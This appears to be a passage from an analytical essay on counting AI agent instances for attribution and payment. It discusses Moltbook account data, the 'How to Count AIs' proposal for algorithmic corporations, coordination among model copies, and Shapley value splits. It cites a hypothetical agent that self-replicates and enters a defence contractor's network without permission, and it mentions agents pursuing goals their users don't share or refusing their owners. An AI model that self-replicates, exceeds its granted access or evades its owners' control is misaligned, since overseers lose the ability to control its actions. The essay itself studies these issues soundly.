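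If C can check answers easily, for instance by running tests on a program, a second attempt adds more value. With two independent attempts that each succeed 70% of the time, at least one succeeds 91% of the time, so q rises from 0 to 0.3.

### Accounts and owners on Moltbook

The researchers in these experiments started every instance themselves, so they didn't need to ask who owned them. On the social network Moltbook, it is unclear who owns each account and what work it does. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agent accounts there. The average of 88 accounts per owner doesn't show how the accounts are distributed, since it would be the same if 16,999 owners had one account each and the last had about 1.48 million.

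The number of accounts that did distinct work is also unknown. Moltbook had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI, and a person could post as an agent by sending a simple web request. Wiz doesn't report how much each account posted. The database contained 4,060 private conversations between agents. If each had two participants, at most 8,120 accounts took part, about 0.5% of the total. The rest may have posted publicly or done nothing.

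The exposed database included the tokens that authenticated each account, so anyone who found them could have acted as any agent on the site. Wiz also edited live posts. While the database was open, a correct record of an account's owner didn't prove who had written its posts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes this as a problem of ambiguous attribution. A mechanism that pays for work needs evidence of which owner did it, as well as which owner registered the name.

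### Two ways to identify an AI agent

Legal scholars face a similar problem when an AI agent causes harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The original and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

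Arbel and colleagues say the law needs two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* ties each action to a human principal, the person the AI acts for. *Thick identity* distinguishes the AI agents themselves by sorting them into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals.

They want thick identity because they don't expect human liability to be enough. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and sometimes pursue goals their users don't share. A penalty could deter an agent by making its goal harder to reach, but only if the penalty falls on the agent that made the decision rather than on a copy with different goals.

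Under thin identity, the eighteen instances count as one agent because they all act for the same user. Under thick identity, they also count as one if they share a single set of goals, but as more than one if their goals have diverged. Neither count measures how much they can do. If they test eighteen routers at the same time, they do eighteen workers' jobs, even if they are legally one agent, but if they all test the same router, the other seventeen may add nothing to the first one's work.

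The proposed solution is an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its official actions would need a secure digital certificate, which would solve the thin problem by making each action traceable to the corporation and its human owners.

Arbel and colleagues expect the thick problem to go away on its own. Agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. The agents in charge would therefore share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose agents chose badly would waste their resources and eventually fail. In the long run, each surviving A-corp would behave like one agent with coherent goals, however many instances it used.

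Nobody has yet tested this prediction about incentives on a working A-corp, and it assumes that the agents in charge have fairly stable goals to protect. The thin half of the proposal is already useful for dividing value, though, because it would give the mechanism a known owner to pay. One person could still set up several A-corps, as a firm might divide its data among shell companies, but the required ownership records would show that they belong to the same person.

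### Whether copies act as one party

If instances of the same model reliably acted together, a mechanism might treat them as one party without looking for an owner. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well copies coordinate without communicating. They asked 16 models 12 questions, such as to name a city, a colour or a month. In one version, any valid answer would do. In the others, the researchers promised a reward either for matching another player's answer or for giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times per version, and 301 people took the same test.

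| Players | How often they agree, with no reward for it | When rewarded for matching | When rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies found a common answer much more often than people did, but they failed 27% of the time when they needed different answers. One person choosing both answers would always succeed at either task. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, an extreme case, gave the same answer 92% of the time when rewarded for matching and 93% of the time when rewarded for differing.

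These results suggest that copies agree mainly because they have the same habits, not because they make a joint decision. Two copies with identical instructions and no randomness would always give the same answer, so they could never succeed when the task was to give different answers. More randomness helped the copies give different answers but made it harder for them to match. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy affected its written reasoning but on average hardly changed the results.

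The same weakness may explain some of the trouble in the self-organising coding teams, where instances often chose the same file. An owner can fix this by giving each instance its own subtask, but the instances' similarity alone doesn't provide that control.

The experiment can't show whether a copy would give up its own reward for another copy, or favour one that worked for a rival, because both players always won or lost together. Until there is evidence that copies do either, two firms that use the same model should count as two owners, however often their agents agree.

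### Four ways to miscount instances

Confusing contribution with control leads to four different mistakes.

The first mistake is to treat accounts as workers. A client who took Moltbook's headline figure as its capacity would expect 1.5 million agents to be available at once, but Wiz's data don't show that even 17,000 were working. If a platform shared its revenue equally among accounts, the average owner would collect 88 shares, whether or not any agents were running on those accounts.

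The opposite mistake is to treat productive instances as fakes. On a parallel coding project, two instances could produce up to 1.82 in the time that one produces 1. If A reported both under one name, it would receive up to 0.91. A filter that removed the second instance because it ran the same model would reduce this amount to 0.5, as it did for A's productive copy.

A third mistake is to treat agreement among instances as independent evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from three OpenAI models by asking each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, in 77% of cases at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases. Forty or more matching answers out of 50 would be overwhelming evidence if they came from independent experts who were usually right, but here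 they were correct only about half the time.

The students wrote their own prompts, so one badly worded question can't explain the result. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. Ding found similar overconfidence in a Claude model from 2026. Agreement was weakly associated with correct answers for every model. But Bara's theorem implies that matching reports alone can't show whether they rest on separate evidence, so a mechanism that paid for 50 pieces of evidence here might be getting only one.

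The last mistake is to treat instances that share an owner as separate bargainers. Suppose C hires the owner of the eighteen instances in the home-network example, and the mechanism gives each instance its own Shapley payment.

| What the eighteen instances do for C | Value | Owner's share if each instance is a player | Owner's share if the owner is one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform eighteen necessary parts of one job | 1 | 18/19 | 1/2 |
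| Can each do the whole job, so one is enough | 1 | 1/19 | 1/2 |
| Complete eighteen separate jobs | 18 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Counting the instances separately gives the owner almost everything in the first case and almost nothing in the second, even though the owner makes only one decision about whether to work for C. Counting them separately does no harm in the third case, because each instance adds a job regardless of what the others do.

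*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) provides a practical way to recognise this mistake. It distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the first kind, the organisation can overrule any agent, so no instance can hold out for a better deal. When the instances belong to different organisations, no organisation can overrule another's agents, so separate shares make sense.

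But common ownership doesn't guarantee control. Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because owners may not be able to control their agents perfectly. If one of the eighteen could refuse to work and its owner could neither overrule nor replace it, that instance would have a real veto, unlike A's second name, and C would have to deal with it separately.
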